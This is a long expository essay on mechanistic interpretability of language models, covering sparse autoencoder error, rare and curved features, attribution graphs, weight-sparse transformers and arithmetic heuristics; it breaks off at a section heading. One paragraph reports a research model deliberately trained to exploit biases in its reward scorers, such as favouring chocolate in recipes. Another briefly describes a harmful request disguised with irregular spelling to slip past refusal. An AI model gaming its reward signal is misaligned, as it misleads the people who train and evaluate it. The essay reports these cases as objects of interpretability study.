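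Predicting the error itself is harder, because the regression has to return a whole list of numbers instead of one. It accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variation, or about half according to the abstract. Since x is the sum of x̂ and the error, x always contains the missing part, and the regression can separate it from the rest if the missing features lie in directions that the dictionary mostly doesn't use. This part of the error should shrink as dictionaries grow and include those features, and the predictable share was smaller for larger SAEs. But the regression doesn't explain what it predicts, because its millions of weights don't identify any property that the missing part represents.

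Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on the same text. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each fragment by the same constant predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors. Large and small SAEs had their large errors in mostly the same places. If a larger dictionary worked by supplying the one feature that a passage needed, the error on that passage would have dropped sharply while errors elsewhere stayed the same. Over the sizes tested, scaling brought a slow general improvement, which gives little reason to expect that the next size up will account for a particular passage with a large error.

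The nonlinear error is the part that the regression could not recover. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the average number of active entries stayed the same. It fell somewhat in other layers, though few SAEs were available for those layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, enlarging the dictionary at the same sparsity will never remove this error. Extrapolating the curves suggests that some linearly predictable error would also remain at very large dictionary sizes.

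To check that the split was meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAE left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54 percent for the linear part. Entries from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability in automated tests. These differences are modest, and even the SAE trained only on the linear part, which supposedly consists of unlearned features, missed more than half of it.

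Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE can give a feature slightly the wrong direction or score, and Engels and colleagues suspect that such mistakes make up most of the nonlinear part. They tested their method on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, so that they knew which features were present. The noise they added to the SAE's output had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes. The method worked less well on artificial data made from random directions.

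They also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best scores. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the SAE is at fault, the problem is more likely in the dictionary's directions than in the scores.

### Does the error affect what the model writes?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model uses the error by putting rebuilt activations into Gemma 2 9B and restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so both affect what the model predicts. This does not show that the nonlinear part carries information. If the SAE gave a feature the wrong direction, restoring the nonlinear part would improve the predictions just by cancelling that mistake.

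Researchers have also disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions damaged its predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later experiments found no such gap when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. This suggests that the random changes in Gurnee's comparison pointed in directions to which the model is unusually insensitive.

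### A dictionary for medicine

If the linear part of the error consists of features that an SAE had no room for, an SAE of the same size should do better when trained on a narrower subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this at Parsed, a London company. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million fragments), and compared these SAEs with general ones from the set that Engels and colleagues used.

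The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than general SAEs, and their error was less linearly predictable. Their entries included infectious mononucleosis and the loss of taste. A general SAE's entries that were active on the same kind of text included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs trained on a model's ordinary training text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did.

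These results are good evidence that part of the remainder is due to the dictionary's size and training text, and so has a description that nobody had yet extracted. They do not show that the whole description is short, because separate dictionaries for medicine, law, cookery and every other subject might together be as long as one giant dictionary.

The nonlinear part of the error also remained. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, but they also report a higher nonlinear fraction than for the general SAEs. They measure that fraction against the total variance of the activations, so a higher value means that the nonlinear part grew, even if the total error shrank.

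### Very many rare features

In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses "dark matter" more narrowly, for features too rare to find. His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places and concluded that at least two orders of magnitude more features, or over a billion, remain to be found.

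O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60 percent of them.

Larger dictionaries may not be enough to find features this rare. A feature that is active on one fragment in a billion would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion fragments on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE. They also count an entry as dead if it has not been active in 10 million fragments, so an entry that had learned this feature perfectly would be counted as dead 99% of the time.

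The training text needed also grows more slowly than the dictionary. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 experiments, it grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of dictionary entries. A dictionary a hundred times larger would therefore train on about 20 times as much text, and each entry would get a fifth as many examples. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break at some point.

Olah thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency unless researchers develop methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient. A feature that nobody can find might still need only one line to describe ("a coffee shop on Valencia Street"). The estimate is loose because it extends a ratio from San Francisco to everything else Claude can discuss, and it assumes that every place Claude can discuss has its own feature.

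### Curved features and dense signals

A feature may also need more than one dimension. The days of the week form a cycle, and Olah suggests that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, treating the cycle as one feature might be more natural than treating it as seven. Researchers call such a shape a *feature manifold*. Engels and colleagues mention that earlier work found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

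A standard SAE can only represent a circle with straight directions. Four entries, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. But a penalty on the sum of the scores favors having many entries spaced around the circle. If the radius is 1, the sum averages about 1.27 with four entries but is close to 1 with many, because only one needs to be active at a time.

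In a small experiment, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs slightly reducing their total loss by tiling a circle with more and more entries.

Dictionary entries that tile a circle can crowd out rare features. If ten evenly spaced entries cover the circle and one is active at a time, the average squared error is 3.2 percent of the squared radius. With twenty entries it is 0.8 percent. If the circle is in use on one fragment in ten, each of the ten extra entries reduces the squared error per fragment by 0.00024 times the squared radius, on average. An entry for an equally strong feature that appears once in a million fragments reduces it by only 0.000001 times the squared radius, so training would favor the extra circle entry by a factor of 240.

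So the number of entries in a dictionary doesn't reliably indicate the number of features in the model. A remainder that seems to require endless new entries may have a short description in terms of angles. But Olah warns that what looks like noise around a curve may be necessary to keep its points the right distance apart.

The unexplained part may also include *dense signals*, which are active on most inputs and spread over so many directions that no sparse list captures them. Engels and colleagues list noise and nonlinear codes as candidates for the unexplained part, and suggest that future SAEs could have a side channel exempt from the sparsity rule.

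A dense signal might still have a short explanation. For example, a token's position in the text could move the activations along a curve that spans hundreds of directions. No small set of dictionary entries would capture the curve, but a single number would locate any point on it. If the signal were noise, it would have no short description, but an explanation of the output wouldn't need to include it.

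### Knowledge without features

These accounts all assume that the missing material is a feature or signal that a better tool would find. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, disputes this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguishes the weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from the strong hypothesis, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. SAEs have produced considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis. Olah's estimate relies on the strong one, because Olah infers that Claude has a feature for each fact it can recall.

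A model may instead combine a smaller number of features. In Lewis Smith's example, six directions, one for each of three colors and three shapes, are enough to represent nine colored shapes, but a large enough dictionary might contain a separate entry for each of the nine. With ten properties that each take ten values, the model needs 100 directions, while a dictionary of every combination needs ten billion entries. In a case like this, adding entries makes the dictionary more accurate but takes it further from the short explanation that exists.

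Lewis Smith's deeper objection is that a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls such knowledge tacit. A network might always move a knight legally in chess because of a collection of circuits and habits, none of which represents the rule. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the results were better on average. That preference comes from the whole search, and the reasons for it may not be represented anywhere. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, and uses it only as a clear case of tacit computation.

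In the discussion below his essay, Lewis Smith adds that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that large enough SAEs would agree on a fixed set of features. As far as he knew, researchers had found no sign of such a set, even in toy models. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 result consistent with this: SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability among the failure modes of SAEs, along with dead and duplicated features. The instability could come from poor training methods as well as from the absence of a true set of features. Smith has since written that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong.

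Reconstruction error cannot settle this dispute, because an SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly and still only list what was present at one layer, without explaining how the model computed it. A behavior may also have a short explanation even if it has no feature of its own. Lewis Smith notes that arithmetic predicts a calculator's answers, however the calculator works inside. Likewise, the rule for knights fits in one sentence whether or not the network represents it anywhere.

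### A test on a single output

Researchers could distinguish between most of these accounts by studying one output at a time. They would choose an answer, replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones, and measure how much of the answer's lead over the next most likely answer disappears. They would then break the error into candidate directions, for instance with a second SAE trained on errors from similar passages. Next, they would restore the directions one at a time, starting with the most effective, and count how many it takes to recover 90 percent of the lost lead. Repeating the procedure across many inputs, dictionary sizes and random starting points would show how that number varies.

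| Main source of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary | Restoring the error on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Sudden drops, one topic at a time | A few directions are enough, and they differ between topics |
| Curved features | Many new entries with similar directions | One small group of directions is enough, and it also works on related inputs |
| A dense signal | Little change | The same large group of directions is needed on nearly every input |
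| The SAE's own mistakes | Little change | The directions change with the SAE's random starting point |
| Many weak contributions | Slow improvement | No small group is enough, and the directions vary with the input |

Parts of a network can compensate for each other, so researchers running this test would have to restore directions in groups as well as singly, and compare them with random directions of the same size. If they found no small group, that result would depend partly on which candidate directions they had tried. Engels and colleagues ran a coarse version of the test by restoring the linear and nonlinear parts as wholes. They found that both parts affect the predictions, but did not measure how many pieces either contains.

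### Rare features and weak contributions

A long tail of rare features makes a description of the whole model long, but it need not add much to the explanation of any one output. Suppose that Olah is right and a complete dictionary has 1.3 billion entries, with about 100 active on a typical fragment of text. Identifying one entry takes about 30 bits, compared with 24 bits in a dictionary of 13 million. Identifying all 100 therefore takes about 660 more bits, or 83 characters. Nobody could read the whole dictionary, but to understand one answer, a reader would have to look up only the entries active on it.

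Rare features can also add up to a noticeable error even if few are active on any one input. If 1.3 billion features are each active on one fragment in a billion, the average fragment has 1.3 of them. An SAE that lacked them all would make errors throughout the text, but one or two additional entries would correct the error on a typical fragment.

Weak contributions are a greater threat to short explanations, because thousands of them may act on the same input. An SAE's error can be the same size whether it misses a few strong features or thousands of weak ones. Suppose an SAE finds 100 equally strong features that account for 82 percent of an activation's squared length, and overlaps between feature directions are small enough to ignore. If the missing features are just as strong, about 22 of them make up the other 18 percent. If they are a tenth as strong, it takes about 2,200, because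 each adds a hundredth as much to the squared length. If they are a hundredth as strong, it takes about 220,000.

Squared length can also understate the importance of weak features. Suppose that each feature affects an answer's score in proportion to the feature's strength, and that a strong one adds 1. The 100 strong features that the SAE found then add 100. If the missing features are the 2,200 weaker ones and all raise the score, they add 220, although they make up less than a fifth of the squared length. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, together they typically change it by only about 5.

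## How long is the account of a single output when researchers trace it?

An account of an output has to include the steps that led to it, which an SAE for a single layer leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present a method developed at Anthropic for tracing the steps from the prompt to the answer. It produces a diagram for one output on one prompt, and the number of parts in the diagram is a measure of the account's length. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

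### Building an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a more readable substitute, a *cross-layer transcoder*. A transcoder has a sparse dictionary like an SAE's, but it learns to predict what an MLP will put out from what the MLP takes in. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the model's running list of numbers at one layer and can add to the predicted output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l is

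ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ,

where aₖ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₗ holds the directions in which those features write at layer l.

The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical fragment. When this dictionary replaced all the MLPs, the model's top prediction for the next fragment matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The original model had completed all of these prompts correctly, but with less than 80 percent confidence.

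To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute. They add the difference between each MLP's true and predicted output, as fixed numbers. They also hold the scaling factors fixed, along with the attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. The corrections would force this match however poor the dictionary was, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

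With attention and scaling fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation. If feature s has strength aₛ on this prompt and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, s contributes aₛwₛₜ to t. These contributions are the edges, or connections, of an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the fragments of the prompt, the active features, the most likely outputs and the corrections. The corrections, called *error nodes*, contribute to other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

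A prompt of ten fragments would have nearly 900 active features, and the edges can run into the millions even for short prompts. An algorithm therefore prunes the graph. It first rescales the inputs to each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. It then finds each node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along every path and adding up the paths. If M is the matrix of shares, the total over paths of every length is

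M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

The default setting keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then discards weak edges between them. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

### Two scores for coverage

Every path of influence traced backward from the output ends at either a fragment of the prompt or an error node, because these are the only nodes in the graph without inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence that ends at the prompt. The *completeness score* is more lenient: it is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

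Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 80 percent of its input from a word in the prompt and 20 percent from another error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With five such steps between the word and the output, completeness would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would fall to 0.33.

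Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the research model's largest cross-layer dictionary. By the replacement score, which is the stricter measure, 39 percent of the influence on the output starts at nodes nobody can interpret. Transcoders whose features write to a single layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

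Path length probably explains most of that difference. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer dictionary and 3.7 for the single-layer one. If each step keeps 80 percent of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 60 percent. At 78 percent per step, 3.7 steps keep 40 percent. A modest loss at each step becomes a large one when an output depends on a long chain.

### Length against coverage for one acronym

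Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to four sizes. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completed with "SG". They counted discarded nodes as errors, so completeness fell as the graph shrank. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Gain per added node | Pairs of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | – | 351 |
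| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 | 1,485 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 | 9,316 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 | 27,730 |

Each of the last 99 nodes adds, on average, about a tenth as much completeness as each of the 28 that bring the graph from 27 nodes to 55. If completeness were a sum in which the ith node contributed 1/i, the gain per node would have fallen about fivefold between those two groups, compared with about 22-fold for contributions of 1/i². This output therefore seems to lie between the 1/i² sum, which a handful of terms can summarize, and the 1/i sum, which needs thousands. This is a rough reading of four points from one prompt, and completeness isn't exactly a sum.

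Each node also needs a label. At ten words each, the labels would take 270 words for the smallest graph and 2,360 for the largest. The number of connections grows faster than the number of nodes, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret at once. Even the full graph would have a completeness below 1, because its error nodes would remain.

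Yet a much shorter account predicts this output: the model writes the initials of the remaining words. This rule applies to other names and is easy to test by changing the name. If the model follows it reliably, the behavior has a short explanation even though the mechanism has hundreds of parts. The graph is useful for learning how the model finds the initials, or why it gets some names wrong.

### Why the published stories are shorter still

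The published diagram for a similar prompt, about a National Digital Analytics Group, has three main paths. Each starts from one word of the name, runs through features for writing that word's initial, and ends at features for writing "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues grouped the diagram's nodes by hand. For example, they put three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the word's first letter mattered here.

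Grouping features this way can make a mechanism look more uniform than it is. Researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. A box labelled *say "during"* would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

The diagrams also omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that mark an arithmetic prompt as being about numbers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of an output the final diagrams account for.

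In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports a one-sentence account of the intermediate step, that the model identifies the state before naming its capital, because the output changed as that account predicted.

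That sentence still leaves out the graph's direct connections from Dallas to Austin. In many experiments of this kind, setting features to zero had too little effect on the output, so the researchers had to set the features to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The accounts therefore predict the direction of a change in the output better than its size.

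A short explanation can also pass an experimental test while leaving out most of the influence on an output. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score answers during training, one of which favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the biases raised the score of that answer only weakly. Several other pathways raised it more, including some from herb features that had no evident connection with chocolate. Yet the answer changed to "vegetables" when the researchers pushed the bias features to negative values, which suggests that exploiting the bias was a real cause of the original answer, though not the largest one.

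### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify, that the published cases are successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying, so it doesn't show what share of Haiku's outputs have short explanations.

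In one failure, someone had disguised a harmful request with irregular spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. The graph contained features related to refusal just before the answer, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so researchers could not trace what had activated those features. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary performing worse on prompts unlike ordinary text. The failure therefore reflects a limitation of the tool. The true mechanism might be quite simple, for instance if the model recovered the intended words and then treated them like any other harmful request.

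Predictions about interventions also become less accurate over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of the substitute and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences compounded from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries made predictions of the effects' directions slightly less accurate and predictions of their sizes much less accurate.

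This too is evidence about the substitute, which can reproduce a model's activations without computing them in the same way. But it means that a graph with few error nodes and a high completeness score may still not show the steps the model took. The graphs did better in a more limited test on 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model.

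Holding attention fixed leaves out another part of the computation. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

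This omission comes from the method, but filling it in could make the accounts much longer. Attention between two positions depends on pairs of features, one from each position. If each position has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for every attention head that links the two positions.

### An earlier account of multiple-choice answers

Two years earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had examined attention on this kind of question in Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion weights (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). They studied how the model turned knowledge of the correct answer into the correct letter, but not how it knew the answer.

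Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, or 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each component added directly to the correct letter's logit relative to the other letters. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80 percent of the positive contributions, and the rest came from many components that each added little. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

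The 45 components are less than 1 percent of the total, but a full account would have more than 45 parts. Thirteen of the 45 are whole MLPs, which the study did not break down into neurons. The count also covers only the last stage of the computation, because the study ranked components by their direct effect on the output. Lieberum and colleagues traced some of the earlier stages but did not validate every part of the circuit they proposed.

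They then looked for a short description of what the most important heads were doing. These heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Three dimensions were enough to capture how the heads chose among the letters A to D. The researchers summarized the procedure in seven lines of pseudocode: find the number of the correct item, go to the label with that number, and copy it. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to rely partly on an item's place in the list and partly on the particular letters.

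The account was short and accurate for questions in the standard format, but only partly correct outside it. Covering other labels would have made it longer. The study shows that researchers could identify important components in a large model with 2023 methods, but not how long a complete account of even this simple skill would be.

### Long mechanisms or an awkward vocabulary

Lindsey and colleagues describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding. They write that a faithful description of Haiku's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large causal graph, even for fairly simple prompts. The mechanisms they could trace support this claim. Nearly every prompt they investigated involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and the acronym graph kept gaining coverage as it grew to 236 nodes. The failures with disguised text and fixed attention do not support the claim,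 because they concern what the method cannot detect.

But these node counts depend on the dictionary used. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen, the single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer dictionary replaced them with features at the first layer, which makes the account much shorter but perhaps less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, and the shorter graph doesn't show this.

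Researchers later had the same difficulty with open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes replications by several organizations, mostly on small models, that reproduced many of the original findings. For example, the smaller Gemma 2 model also used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped it. But in many other cases, error nodes were so common that researchers could not trace the important circuits.

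Like SAEs, transcoders can also break a curve into many separate features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* gives the number helix as an example. Models appeared to find a word that rhymes with "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for the rhyme itself. The researchers could not tell whether the models really combine several rough rules or whether the transcoder had split a single rule into pieces, which would make the graph longer than the mechanism it describes.

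A more accurate substitute does not always produce more complete graphs. In one experiment on GPT-2, further training brought the substitute's outputs closer to the real model's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how complete the graphs are, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. By then, other researchers had extended attribution graphs to attention, but nobody had reproduced that extension on open models.

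### Training a network to have short circuits

Researchers can also change the network instead of the tool. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

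Researchers tested sparse and ordinary, dense language models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct completion. The circuits in sparse models were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

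One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the model did fail on longer lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers' correct prediction is strong evidence for the account, because they had not used those inputs to find the circuit.

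The sixteenfold difference suggests that the length of a mechanism depends on the network as well as the task. But some of the difference may come from the units. The sizes of the dense circuits were counts of individual neurons and channels, which are poor units for describing a dense model because of superposition. Counting features from a good dictionary instead might reduce the difference.

For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero shortened its circuits but made its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had better predictions and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also picked the three circuits they interpreted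 by hand because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense model at each layer. Their results are preliminary, and the sparse model, like a transcoder, may reproduce the dense model's activations through a different computation.

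*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines still smaller units and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own interpretations. This was not true of the dense models tested for comparison, which included Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million weights, a thousandth as many as Chinchilla. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

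## Do some abilities consist of many small rules and stored facts?

Researchers can shorten a network's circuits by forcing most of its weights to zero, but ordinary training sometimes produces a compact mechanism too. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that nine plus five makes two on a twelve-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock and found that it used trigonometry.

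The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine. Identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

then give it the angle of the sum. Multiples of 113 drop out, because they amount to whole turns. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that comes close at one usually falls well short at another.

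That account takes two paragraphs, while a table of all 12,769 sums would take about 87,000 bits, or nearly 11,000 characters. A reader can also use the account to predict that rotating one of the angles will move the answer by the matching number of hours.

Networks of this kind often begin with something closer to the table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes *grokking*, in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. The network answers the training examples correctly both before and after the change, so correct answers alone don't show whether the mechanism behind them is long or short.

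### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their method looks much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models: Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion weights), Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J. They concentrated on the smaller Llama, which got about 95 percent of their problems right, compared with around 40 percent for Pythia and GPT-J. The problems, such as "226 − 68 =", used numbers up to 300. These models treat each of these numbers as a single fragment of text, so they have to produce the whole answer in one step.

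The researchers identified the parts that matter by replacing one part's output with its output on a different problem and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads, six for addition and twenty for multiplication, carry the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the second half of the network then write the answer there. In each of these 16 layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5 percent) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for one operation were unique to it.

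Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, and many of the plots showed a recognizable pattern. They sorted the patterns into five types of rule, or *heuristic*:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range
- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder
- its digits fit a template, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place
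- the two numbers are equal
- the result belongs to a small set of unrelated values (in division only)

An algorithm then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that applied to k problems, it took the k problems on which a neuron was most active, or on which the neuron did most to promote the right answer, and counted how many of them the rule applied to. If at least 60 percent did, the neuron matched the rule. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

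The threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. A rule about even numbers applies to half of all problems, so a neuron with an unrelated pattern would overlap with it by about 50 percent by chance. For a rule about one particular remainder after division by 15, the chance overlap is below 7 percent. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they set the threshold by estimating the rate of false matches by hand. The 91 percent therefore probably includes some neurons that follow their rule only loosely.

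### How overlapping rules pick one answer

On the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It can do this without first computing the result. On a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, problems with results from 150 to 180 form a diagonal band, and the neuron only has to detect that band.

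Suppose three other rules favor results that end in 8, results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3, and results from 130 to 160. If each rule adds one point, the correct answer, 158, gets four points and no other number gets more than three. Removing the rule about the last digit leaves 152, 155 and 158 tied, but 158 still wins if any other single rule is removed.

The experiments on Llama are consistent with this account. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, then tested the model on problems the rule covered. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. They give two reasons why accuracy did not collapse: some neurons respond to only some of the problems their rule covers, and the remaining rules still favor the right answer.

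In a second experiment, they chose neurons for each problem whose rules matched it. Switching these off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

Pythia also showed no sign of grokking during training. The neurons in the final bag of heuristics appeared gradually, and at earlier stages they already accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution. The earliest stage examined came after 23,000 training steps, because the model was poor at arithmetic before that. It could have used a different method before then, but not one that added well.

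### Five types and 3,200 neurons

The five types of rule fit into a short list, but the rules themselves do not. At ten words per neuron, describing the 3,200 neurons for addition would take 32,000 words. A compact code might use 20 bits to record each neuron's rule and strength, for a total of 64,000 bits, or 8,000 characters.

Whether the short list is an explanation depends on what it has to predict. Anyone who knows the types can work out which neurons to remove to spoil a given answer, so the list is enough to predict the outcome of the second experiment. But it doesn't help predict the answer itself, just as someone who knows that a tax code consists of rates, thresholds and exemptions still can't work out what they owe.

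A much shorter explanation of the answers is that the model adds correctly. This is true of 97 percent of the smaller Llama's additions with numbers up to 300. There are 90,601 such problems, and marking the roughly 2,700 that the model gets wrong takes about 17,600 bits, plus the bits needed to record the wrong answers.

A list of rules would justify its length if it predicted Llama's arithmetic mistakes, but so far it hardly does. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail where too few rules applied. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, however, the problems it got wrong matched more rules on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on those problems. The bag of heuristics is therefore better evidence about how Llama adds than about what it will write, and for now the much shorter description "it adds" predicts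 the output.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

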